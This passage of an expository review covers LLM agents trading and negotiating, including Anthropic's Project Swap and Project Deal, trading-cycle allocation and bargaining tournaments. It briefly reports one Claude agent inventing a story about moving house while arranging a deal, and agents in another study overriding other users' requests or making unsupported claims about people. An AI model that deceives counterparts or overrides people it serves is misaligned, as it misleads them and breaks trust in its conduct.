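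Each player has 10 coins a round to spend on resources or on the port's health, which falls by 25 points every round. If the port's health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise the player with the most points wins. Players earn points by collecting particular combinations of Culture, Legacy, Science, Government and Finance. The Politician, for example, can make Government for 2 coins a unit and Culture or Legacy for 3, but can get Science and Finance only by trading. Since only one player can win, a competitive player may have reason to refuse a trade that helps both sides if it helps a rival more.

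The player makes an offer in response to a prompt that lists the resources it still needs and asks how much of one resource it wants and which of its own it will give in return. The prompt also includes instructions to think step by step and consider its personality, followed by four worked examples. The last column of the table shows what the player gives up for each unit it receives if it trades the resource it makes most easily.

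| Personality in the example | Example offer | Coins per unit received |
|---|---|---|
| Strives for fairness | 2 Government for 1 Culture | 4 |
| Logical | 1 Science for 1 Legacy | 2 |
| Risk-taking | 3 Culture for 2 Government | 3 |
| Not stated | No offer | – |

The acceptance prompt is similar. It names the partner, states what the player would receive and give up, and asks for a yes or no. In two of its four examples the player accepts, and in the other two it refuses to give up a resource it needs for its own goal. Neither refusal is about a poor exchange ratio.

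### Example offers can steer the trades

In every example offer, the player gives at least as many units as they request. According to the example, the risk-taking player's offer might "seem aggressive", although the player gives three units for two. A model that imitates these examples will make equal or generous offers whatever its own tendencies are, and may treat a generous offer as aggressive.

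Slumbers and colleagues didn't vary the examples, so the size of this effect is unknown. The rewritten prompt that led Gemini 2.5 Flash to make larger trades in the chip game is only indirect evidence, because its sample offers were one of several changes.

Instructions can affect acceptance in the same way. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of how opening prices affect final ones in negotiations, told buyers to accept if the item was really good or came with extras, so that fewer negotiations would end without a deal. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but it makes the acceptance rate useless as a measure of how willing the model is to agree.

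The examples do not fully determine what the agents offer. In their main experiment, Slumbers and colleagues gave each player an angle for its social value orientation, or how much it cares about others' results compared with its own. At 0° a player cares only about itself, at 45° it cares equally about itself and the others, and at a negative angle it wants the others to do worse. Each group had players at −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The prompt also explained which angles count as competitive, individualist, prosocial or altruistic.

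Slumbers and colleagues called an offer fair if the player gave as many units as it asked for, generous if it gave more, and selfish if it gave less. Players with low angles made selfish offers far more often than those with high angles and also rejected more trades. One player at 0° asked for one Legacy and one Science in return for one Finance, which is outside the range of the examples. In its reasoning, it cited its individualist orientation as a reason to ignore fairness.

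Sometimes the personality seems to change only the reasoning. A player at −15° gave up a unit of Legacy, its least valuable resource, to get the Finance it needed for its goal. It justified this at length as a way to maximise its own gains at others' expense, but an altruistic player might well have accepted the same trade.

### How well the Mars players matched people

In the original study, Janssen and colleagues observed 19 groups of five students. They used a survey to sort most of the students into four types, according to whether they favoured hierarchy or equality and the individual or the community. Slumbers and colleagues gave agents descriptions of the same four types and compared the results. The table shows how often players used a "dirty card" when they could. These cards earn a player points but harm the port's health.

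| Type | Number of people | Dirty cards, people | Dirty cards, agents | Spent on port health, people | Spent on port health, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 11 | 14.3% | 15% | 51 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 26 | 14% | 13% | 53 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 33 | 11.5% | 7% | 52 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8 | 8% | 4% | 48 | 32 |

The four types rank in the same order for dirty cards among people and agents, which Slumbers and colleagues regard as their best evidence of a match. But one group had only 8 people and another had 11, so the human order could easily be due to chance. Spending on the port's health matched badly, because people of all four types spent about the same, while communitarian agents spent roughly twice as much as individualist ones. Scores matched only in part. Egalitarian individualists did best among both people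 and agents, but hierarchical communitarians came last among agents and tied for second among people.

Slumbers and colleagues did not compare the agents' trades with those of people, so their study can't show whether the agents' offers and refusals resemble people's. They may at least have been able to compare the number of trades, which Janssen and colleagues had recorded in the human games.

The survival rates are another sign that an assigned orientation doesn't work like a human one. The port survived in 81% of the games with mixed angles. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) found that only 15 of 41 human groups survived in an online version. Yet 82% of the people whose results they analysed were prosocial, while three of the five agents in each group were individualist or competitive. Slumbers and colleagues suggest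 that the model may have a tendency to cooperate that the angles can't override, or that regular meetings helped. The model wrote the whole conversation for these meetings at once, with everyone's personality in view, which probably made agreement easier than it is between five separate people. The human results also vary a lot, as 18 of the 19 groups survived in the original card game.

### What an assigned personality changes

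A few adjectives in the prompt can strongly affect how often agents reach a deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over consumer products. GPT-4o agents with no assigned personality reached a deal in 37% of negotiations. The rate rose to 71% when the prompt described them in terms such as very kind and cooperative, and fell to 1% when it described them as very unkind, uncooperative and selfish. DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents given the unkind description reached no deals.

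The disagreeable agents still made counteroffers and moved away from their opening prices about as much as usual, but they hardly ever accepted an offer. A selfish trader would behave differently, because never accepting a profitable offer means giving up the profit. Keluskar and colleagues also tried more neutral wording and found that the hostile adjectives had exaggerated the effect, and that the remaining effect depended on the model.

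People's personalities seem to affect their results less than agents' assigned personalities do. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, compared 248 human conversations about a disputed online purchase with simulated ones, using agents with personalities drawn from the human data. No personality trait predicted how well people scored. In all three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agents with higher assigned agreeableness got worse results. The models may have learned the stereotype that agreeable people give in, and fit it more consistently than agreeable people do.

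So when an agent told to be cooperative makes a generous offer, or one told to take risks makes a bold one, this mostly shows how the model plays that role. To find out how it trades by default, researchers need a comparison group with no assigned personality. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) included one among the seven personas it tested in a buying and selling game. Neither barter study reports such a group. Removing the personalities would not have been enough, because one study also gave its agents advice about small first trades and the other gave them sample offers.

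## Claude agents that swap books and sell goods for their owners

In most of the experiments so far, each agent got the value of its goods from a prompt. An agent that trades for a real person has to find out that value before it can tell a good offer from a bad one. Anthropic has run two markets in which its employees exchanged real belongings through Claude agents. The more recent one is closer to the other barter experiments because the employees swapped books.

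In Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. Colliander (2026) puts their number at 201 in a Swedish news article, *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented them on an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

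### What a five-minute chat reveals

Each employee also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agents captured their owners' preferences. On average, an agent's ranking put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its owner's, while random guessing would average 50%.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for trading. Suppose that people's liking for books and the agents' estimates of it follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$. The chance of ordering a pair correctly is then

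$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and a $P$ of 61% implies a correlation of about 0.34. If such an agent could simply take whichever of the ten books it thought best, its owner would get on average only about a third of the improvement over a random book that they would get by choosing in person. No amount of skilful haggling can recover the rest. This fits Anthropic's finding that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

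Agents' mistakes about what their owners want also affect whether a swap benefits both owners. If each of two agents thinks its owner would prefer the other's book, and each has a 61% chance of being right, both owners gain in only 37% of swaps. One gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. The real odds were probably much better, because people had brought books they wanted to get rid of. Almost any other book may have been an improvement, so the agents were mostly competing for the popular ones.

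### Three people who cannot trade in pairs

Two people with one book each can only swap or not swap, so they trade only if each wants the other's book. Traders with many units of each good can instead adjust the quantities until both sides gain.

Suppose Ana holds book a and wants b, Ben holds b and wants c, and Cem holds c and wants a. Each would rather keep their own book than take the remaining one. If Ana and Ben swap, Ana gets the book she wants, but Ben gets one he likes less than his own. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no two of them can make a trade that benefits both. But all three get their first choice if Ben gives his book to Ana, Cem gives his to Ben, and Ana gives hers to Cem.

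They could reach the same result in two ordinary swaps if Ben first took a from Ana and then offered it to Cem for c. Between the swaps, Ben would hold a book he likes less than the one he gave up, and if Cem traded with somebody else first, Ben would be left with that book. An agent that accepts only swaps that immediately benefit its owner would refuse the first swap, and an agent that accepts it needs to know what Cem wants.

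The risk is smaller if Ben prefers book a to his own, as he may well do if he wanted to give his away. The first swap then benefits both sides, and the second improves on it. So swaps between two people can achieve a lot in a market of unwanted books.

### Top trading cycles

A method called top trading cycles finds these longer exchanges systematically. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. It works on everyone's ranking of the goods:

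1. Each person points to the owner of the book they like best among those still available. A person who likes their own book best points to themselves.
2. Following the pointers from one person to the next must eventually lead back to somebody already visited, so there is always at least one closed loop. Everyone in a loop receives the book they pointed to and leaves the market with it.
3. The people who are left point again, and the process repeats until nobody remains.

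Suppose Dana and Eli join the other three, with books d and e, and everyone now ranks their own book last.

| Person | Brings | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | b | e | c | d |
| Ben | b | c | a | d | e |
| Cem | c | a | d | b | e |
| Dana | d | b | c | a | e |
| Eli | e | a | c | b | d |

Ana points to Ben, Ben to Cem and Cem to Ana, so these three exchange books and leave. Dana points to Ben and Eli to Ana, but nobody points to Dana or Eli, so they stay for the second round. Only books d and e remain, and Dana and Eli swap them.

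The result is efficient if nobody is indifferent between two books. Nobody ends up with a book they like less than their own, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Nobody can gain by lying about their rankings, either. Whoever wants Ana's book, directly or through a chain of other people, stays in the market as long as Ana does, so she can try for her favourite first without losing her chance at her second choice.

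An open trading floor gives no such assurance, because the agent with e may trade with somebody else while Ana's agent holds out for b. An agent there has a reason to settle early for a fairly good book. It faces the same choice between a sure gain and a possibly better one that led to forced regret in the chip game.

Top trading cycles can also help separate the losses that a market like Anthropic's may suffer from poor information and from poor trading. An experimenter can run the method on the owners' true rankings and again on the rankings that the agents inferred from the chats, then judge both results by the true rankings. The difference between the results is the loss from poor information. Any further loss in the actual market comes from the trading.

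The method has a weakness as a standard of fairness because it favours people who bring popular books. The next table compares top trading cycles with the allocation that has the highest total score, where a first choice scores 1, a last choice scores 0 and the others are evenly spaced between.

| Person | Top trading cycles | Highest total score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | b (1.00) | e (0.75) |
| Ben | c (1.00) | c (1.00) |
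| Cem | a (1.00) | d (0.75) |
| Dana | e (0.25) | b (1.00) |
| Eli | d (0.25) | a (1.00) |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the second allocation, Ana and Cem each give up a quarter of a point, and Dana and Eli each gain three quarters. This allocation is better on average and more equal. But Ana and Cem would do better by trading only with Ben, so agents that care only about their own owners would not agree to it. A market of selfish agents can therefore score 0.70 here, well short of 0.90, without having traded badly.

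### Ruthless agents, cooperative agents and better models

Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Colliander, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how some of the cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could bring one home.

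The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus raised the score by about 0.12. Colliander doesn't define the scale. If it ran evenly from a person's tenth choice to their first, ruthlessness would move them up less than a fifth of a place, and the better model would move them up about one place.

Ruthlessness may have achieved so little because an agent can't demand two books for one. It can refuse a mediocre book and wait, or talk up its own, but the other agent can trade with someone else. In Keluskar and colleagues' simulated haggling, where each agent had only one partner, hostile adjectives in the prompt nearly eliminated deals. A ruthless agent with many possible partners can lose several and still find a trade.

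The figure of 0.02 also compares the two kinds of agent with each other, so it is weak evidence of how instructions affect a whole market. In the example above, if Ana's agent insists on b instead of taking e, Ana gains 0.25 and Dana loses 0.75. If cooperative agents yield to ruthless ones, the ruthless agents' advantage should shrink as more agents become ruthless, because fewer are left to yield.

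The model's larger effect may come from understanding the chat better rather than from bargaining better. A stronger model might work out, for example, that somebody who enjoys long family histories would probably like a particular novel. Since the agents' main handicap was knowing too little about their owners, even a modest improvement in understanding could matter more than a tougher manner. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving Haiku the ranking that Opus inferred and letting it trade on that.

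### Project Deal, where agents had money

With money, Ana, Ben and Cem could each sell to one person and buy from another, so nobody would have to find the whole loop. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes an earlier market that used money and ran for a week in December 2025.

The traders were 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. It turned the answers into a prompt for each person's agent. The agents then posted offers in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and haggled in ordinary language with no fixed protocol. The owners could not step in or approve deals. Afterwards they met to exchange the goods, and each received a gift card for $100, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

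Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets counted, an all-Opus one, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

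The next table shows how people's results changed when Opus represented them instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
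| Selling price, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2 or $3 is fairly large. The prices of a few items differed far more. Opus sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $35. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

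These price differences are probably real but may be somewhat overestimated. Anthropic can compare only completed sales, and it notes that Opus may also have been better at spotting good opportunities. Its most striking comparison, in which Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, is less reliable. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so the two groups of deals must also have differed in other ways, such as which items they involved.

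A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, while each extra deal should leave both people better off. But only one agent can buy each item, so Haiku users might otherwise have made some of the extra deals that Opus users made. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real one had 186, and the other three averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. So there is little sign that weaker agents reduced the amount of trade, although they did change who benefited from it.

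Poor information caused trouble here too. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had judged his taste so well, but he probably wouldn't have bought it himself. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

### Aggressive instructions and asking prices

Some owners wanted their agents to bargain hard, and one asked his agent to start with very low offers when buying. Another owner wanted to seem nice to his co-workers, so he told his agent not to haggle.

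Aggressive sellers were about as likely as others to sell an item. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than the reruns of Project Swap, because the owners chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may have different goods or worse judgement about prices. Correcting for the asking price may also remove part of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure, because a high first price is one of an aggressive seller's main tools. In the older price games between copies of one model, final prices stayed close to opening ones. The result therefore shows only that telling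 an agent to be tough adds little once the owner has set the price, and a high asking price may still help.

### Deals that felt fair

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Haiku agents got worse prices for their owners, but this difference did not show in the owners' fairness ratings.

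An average near 4 is a weak test of fairness, because the average would also be 4 if participants had rated half of the deals 1 and the other half 7. The near-identical averages are more informative, because if Haiku's owners had generally felt that they had lost out, their ratings should have shifted.

The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred the one with Haiku. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people often don't notice a weaker agent. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant. The data fit a moderate preference for Opus about as well as no preference.

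People may well miss the difference. An owner who told Claude she would take $30 for a bike and then received $38 has gained from the sale, and she can't see that another agent would have got $65. People may be rating whether a deal beat their own outside option, regardless of how evenly it divided the gain.

A better price for one side does not always make a deal less fair. Suppose the bike was worth $30 to its seller and $100 to its buyer, whose agent had advertised a budget of up to $100. At $65, each would gain $35, while at $38 the seller would gain $8 and the buyer $62. By getting $65, the seller's stronger agent would have made the division more equal.

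Anthropic's conclusion about inequality still holds. If people can't tell that a better agent would have got them more, they have no reason to complain or switch. Customers in an ordinary market can compare prices, but after a private negotiation there is often no other price to compare.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond Anthropic. Its employees volunteered, probably trust Claude more than most people do, and were trading with colleagues they would see again. In Project Deal they were spending company money, and in Project Swap the worst likely outcome was getting a book they found dull. People with more at stake might set tighter limits, check the results more carefully, or give their agents more reason to deceive. Every agent in both markets was a Claude model, so the markets can't show how Claude would fare against another company's agent, although large differences between models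 also appear in simulated bargaining. The models used in Project Deal are also now a year old.

### Loyalty to an owner

In the example with five books, Ana's agent could take e and let Dana have b. Someone concerned with the whole group would approve, since Dana would gain more than Ana would lose. Ana might reasonably object that her agent gave her favourite book to a stranger.

Whether the agent was disloyal depends on what Ana wanted. The employee who didn't want to haggle with his co-workers cared about his reputation as well as his purchases, so an agent that bargained hard for him would have served him badly. Making a concession that the owner has approved is part of the agent's job. In Project Swap, however, Anthropic chose the instructions. If it told an agent to look after everyone, the owner got less because of generosity they hadn't asked for, though some might have gladly agreed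 to it.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how their lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side, as Loupia (2026) describes the question in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its owner during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic declined to comment.

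A signed mandate would settle cases like Ana's if it stated whether the agent may give something up for others. It would do less for the person on the other side, who has not signed it. A lawyer can press hard for one client partly because the other side usually has a lawyer too, but the results of Project Deal cast doubt on whether two owners' agents will be as evenly matched. If one agent runs on Opus and the other on Haiku, one owner may regularly get worse terms without knowing it, even when both agents are completely loyal. Rules against lying would not help if the stronger agent wins by arguing better.

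A law firm would normally refuse to represent both sides of one negotiation, but Claude represented everyone in both of Anthropic's markets. A company in that position decides how its model treats the other side, and its choice affects both owners. If it makes the model slightly more generous to strangers, each owner loses a little when their own agent gives way and gains a little when the other one does. In a market where everybody uses the same model, the two effects could roughly balance, and people might be better off overall because more deals go through. But if the other side used a ruthless agent from another company, the generous agent's owner would take the loss without the gain.

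Anthropic's researchers also compared agents with financial professionals. According to Colliander, they pointed out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Two brokers can both follow the price rule, but it is hard to apply to a used bike, which has no market price. Two agents haggling over the bike can't both get the best possible price. A test of understanding is more practical, and Project Swap showed how one might work by comparing an agent's ranking of books with its owner's. An agent that orders only 61% of pairs correctly can choose the wrong book even when it is acting loyally.

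*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. But agents' loyalty to their own users was probably not the main cause of every failure. Some group orders failed because agents placed them before reading their messages, and making agents read first rescued more of these orders than simply retrying did.

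In the book market, a single agent that had talked to everyone could run the top trading cycles algorithm, so nobody would have to haggle. The result would still depend on how well the agent had understood each person. The agent would also have to choose between an allocation that gives Ana her first choice and one that gives it to Dana.

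## Large bargaining tournaments and the power of the agent that decides

In Project Deal, Opus got better prices than Haiku both when it sold and when it bought, but the prices alone don't show whether it made better offers, made better decisions about which offers to accept, or both. A tournament in which every agent meets every other in both roles can show how much each side contributes to the result. The largest tournaments so far involve money, so their results apply only partly to barter.

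### An appeal for money with nothing in return

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among fifteen agents. In each game, a holder has $100 and a requester tries to get some of it for a good cause. According to its prompt, the holder won the money in a lottery and may donate or invest if it finds that reasonable, but should prioritize keeping as much as possible. The requester may appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but may not threaten or deceive. Each side takes up to ten turns. A judge model reads the holder's replies and counts every explicit promise of dollars as a transfer.

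The requester has nothing to offer, so no transfer can benefit both sides. The holder keeps the full $100 by refusing, so a purely selfish holder would refuse ten times in a row. But in a swap, an agent that always refuses misses every gain from trade.

Holders gave away about a fifth of the money on average. They gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%.

Sakhawat and Sadab introduced the game earlier in 2026 as the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, and every model they tested scored higher at resisting than at persuading. The rules make this likely, since a holder can resist by repeating one word, while a requester has to change the holder's decision. Their more informative result is that the two skills had a correlation of only 0.33, and Sadab and colleagues later found an even weaker one of 0.17. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the better requesters, but as a holder it gave away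 30% of its money, more than any other proprietary model in the tournament. The prompt allowed reasonable donations, so whether that is a weakness depends on what the model's owner would have wanted.

### Splitting the variance between the two sides

If a holder gives away $60 in one game, the requester may have been persuasive or the holder may have been easy to persuade. To separate the two, Sadab and colleagues treat the share transferred in each game as a sum:

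$$y_{rhk} = \mu + R_r + H_h + M_{rh} + e_{rhk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all games. $R_r$ is how much more requester $r$ gets than the average requester, and $H_h$ is how much more holder $h$ gives than the average holder. $M_{rh}$ is the effect of the pairing, for example if a requester does well only against one holder. $e_{rhk}$ is the effect of whatever else happened in game $k$.

Each pair met four or six times in the same roles, so differences between those games are noise. If a pair's average differs from the average expected from its two members' records by more than noise would explain, the difference is attributed to the pairing. The holder accounted for 46.7% of the variance in transfers, the requester for 2.1% and the pairing for 3.0%. Nearly all of the remaining 48% was noise, so the result of a single game is hard to predict even for someone who knows both agents well.

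A few unusual agents account for much of the holder's share. Three holders, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, never lost a game and gave away less than 2% on average. Two other agents, which Sadab and colleagues had fine-tuned to persuade, gave money away very easily.

| Agents included | Games | Variance due to holder | Variance due to requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 46.7% | 2.1% |
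| Without the three holders that never lost | 839 | 41.4% | 3.1% |
| Without the two fine-tuned agents | 779 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22.3% | 4.3% |

The last row is the better guide to ordinary models. The holder's share of the variance there is still about five times the requester's, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 8.9. Because variances are squared, these ratios make the contrast look larger than it is in dollars. The typical dollar difference between holders is a little more than twice that between requesters in the last row, and nearly five times in the first.

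A share of variance measures how much the agents differ, which isn't quite the same as how much power each side has. If all fifteen holders had refused everything, the holder's share would have been zero, even though the holders would have decided every game. The requesters may simply have been more alike than the holders.

### Rewording the request

Sadab and colleagues tested that possibility by changing what the requesters wrote. In half of the games, the requester spoke for one identifiable person in need, and in the other half for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. Psychologists have long debated whether people give more to a single named victim than to a group.

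The instruction changed the messages. Requesters named a protagonist in 80% of their turns when they spoke for one person and in 44% when they spoke for a group. But holders gave 19.8% of the money to requesters speaking for one person and 22.0% to those speaking for a group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, ruled out a difference of more than about $6.50 per game in either direction.

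This is good evidence about one change of wording, but weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Both versions were sincere appeals for charity from requesters that had to be honest. An offer to pay the money back, or proof that the cause exists, might have worked much better. Messages that asked for a specific amount were also associated with larger transfers, even after controlling for which agents were playing. The transfers may partly explain the requests, because a holder that has started to give attracts more of them.

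### The first refusal

The size of the first concession strongly predicts how the game will end. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games. That share rose to 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50, and to 95% when it was above $50.

Holders that often refused the opening request also lost less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across the fifteen agents. Some of that correlation is built in, because the first gift counts toward the total loss. Sadab and colleagues therefore measured refusals in one half of each agent's games and losses in the other half, and the correlation was −0.75. This removes the effect of shared luck, but a holder that tends to give a lot on the first turn will still tend to have a larger total loss. Holders can also keep their losses low without often refusing the opening request. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused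 only 27% of opening requests, but its first gifts averaged less than $5 and it lost just 11% of its money.

Training can strengthen or weaken this behaviour. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always does the persuading and almost never declines anything. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards.

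The training seems to have made the model only slightly better as a requester. It collected 20% of holders' money, compared with 9% for the original model, but half of the original model's 70 games as a requester ended on the first turn because of technical failures and counted as zero. In the other games, the original model must have averaged about 18%. So a sales assistant trained this way might become only slightly more persuasive and lose most of its resistance.

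For the opposite test, they trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns in which the two Grok models refused to give anything. They trained a separate copy on turns by successful requesters. The table shows how much of the money changed hands when the four versions played each other.

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

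The untrained holder already gave away nearly everything, so a better requester could gain little more from it. Against two other small models, the trained requester collected 68% of the money, up from 44%. Requesting skill therefore increases the requester's share, as long as the holder is willing to give.

The trained holder would be a risky template for a barter agent. It learned only from refusals and kept the full $100 in 98% of its games. Nobody tested whether it could still recognise an offer worth accepting.

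### Five models haggling over 600 items

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed a university notice about a study of bargaining among five leading models. The notice did not name the study or the winner. The study is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which has several Yale authors, 15,000 negotiations and five models. The models all date from 2025 and were no longer leading by the time of the notice.

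A buyer and a seller haggle over one item for up to ten rounds, and the seller posts the first price. The buyer may pay at most $b$ and the seller may accept no less than $s$, and each limit is private. If they agree on a price $p$, the seller gets a share of $(p - s)/(b - s)$ of the gains and the buyer gets the rest. As in the earlier price games, the models can lose value only by failing to agree, whereas in a swap of many units they can also lose it by trading too little.

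Every model played both roles against all five models, including itself, over the same 600 items. The table covers the 400 items where a deal could benefit both sides.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
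| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles and also completed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round. With a cost of $60, it would open at about $182, and two concessions at that rate would bring it down to $85. If the buyer's limit is $100, that price leaves the seller 62% of the gains.

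Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It reached the fewest deals even though it conceded fastest, which might be expected to make agreement more likely. It also spent the fewest rounds bargaining.

Bergemann and colleagues link the results to opening prices, patience and the pace of concessions, but five models are too few to tell which of these mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and still got nearly as large a share as o3. The prompt also included advice to open aggressively and pace concessions carefully, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed that advice.

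Differences of this size can look small as a percentage of the price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than when the agents were equally capable. On a $1,000 phone, that is $20, but if the most the buyer would pay is only $100 above the least the seller would accept, it is a fifth of the total possible gain from the trade. Practical Ecommerce's discussion of Project Deal notes that most online purchases have fixed prices, which leaves nothing to negotiate.

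### Warm and dominant agents

In the MIT competition, the differences between agents came from their prompts. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 participants from more than 40 countries to write these prompts. The agents then played 180,098 negotiations, with each agent facing every other agent twice in each exercise.

In one exercise of the final round, agents negotiated only the price of a chair. In the other two, a rental contract and a job contract, they negotiated several terms, so a side could concede a term it cared little about in return for one it cared about more. This is the closest any of these tournaments comes to complementary endowments, although the agents trade concessions rather than goods.

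GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own needs). Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how results varied with the two ratings.

| | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | more often | longer talks, which more often failed |
| Value claimed in the chair sale, all negotiations | higher | higher |
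| Points earned in the contracts, all negotiations | higher | no clear effect |
| Points earned in the contracts, completed deals only | lower | higher |
| Value created for both sides, all negotiations | higher | no clear effect |
| Value created for both sides, completed deals only | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The two rows on points earned are consistent because an agent can earn less per deal but more overall if it reaches deals more often. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a colder one reaches a deal in 70% and earns 50. The warm agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the colder one 35. Warm agents created more value because they avoided impasses. There is no sign that they were better at finding the right concessions to exchange in the deals they reached.

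Nobody assigned the prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The large number of negotiations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew on only a few hundred different prompts. In the transcripts, gratitude and positive language went with successful deals, but agents may also use more of this language because a deal is already going well.

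In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will probably keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A Blue player that can't cross the board without a red chip is in that position. The holder with $100 is in the opposite position, because it loses nothing by ending the conversation.

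Results are similar when agents differ only in the instructions people give them. In *Agentic Interactions*, a market experiment, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and outcomes varied, if anything, more than when people negotiated directly. Who had designed an agent affected outcomes as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more.

### When everyone picks the tougher agent

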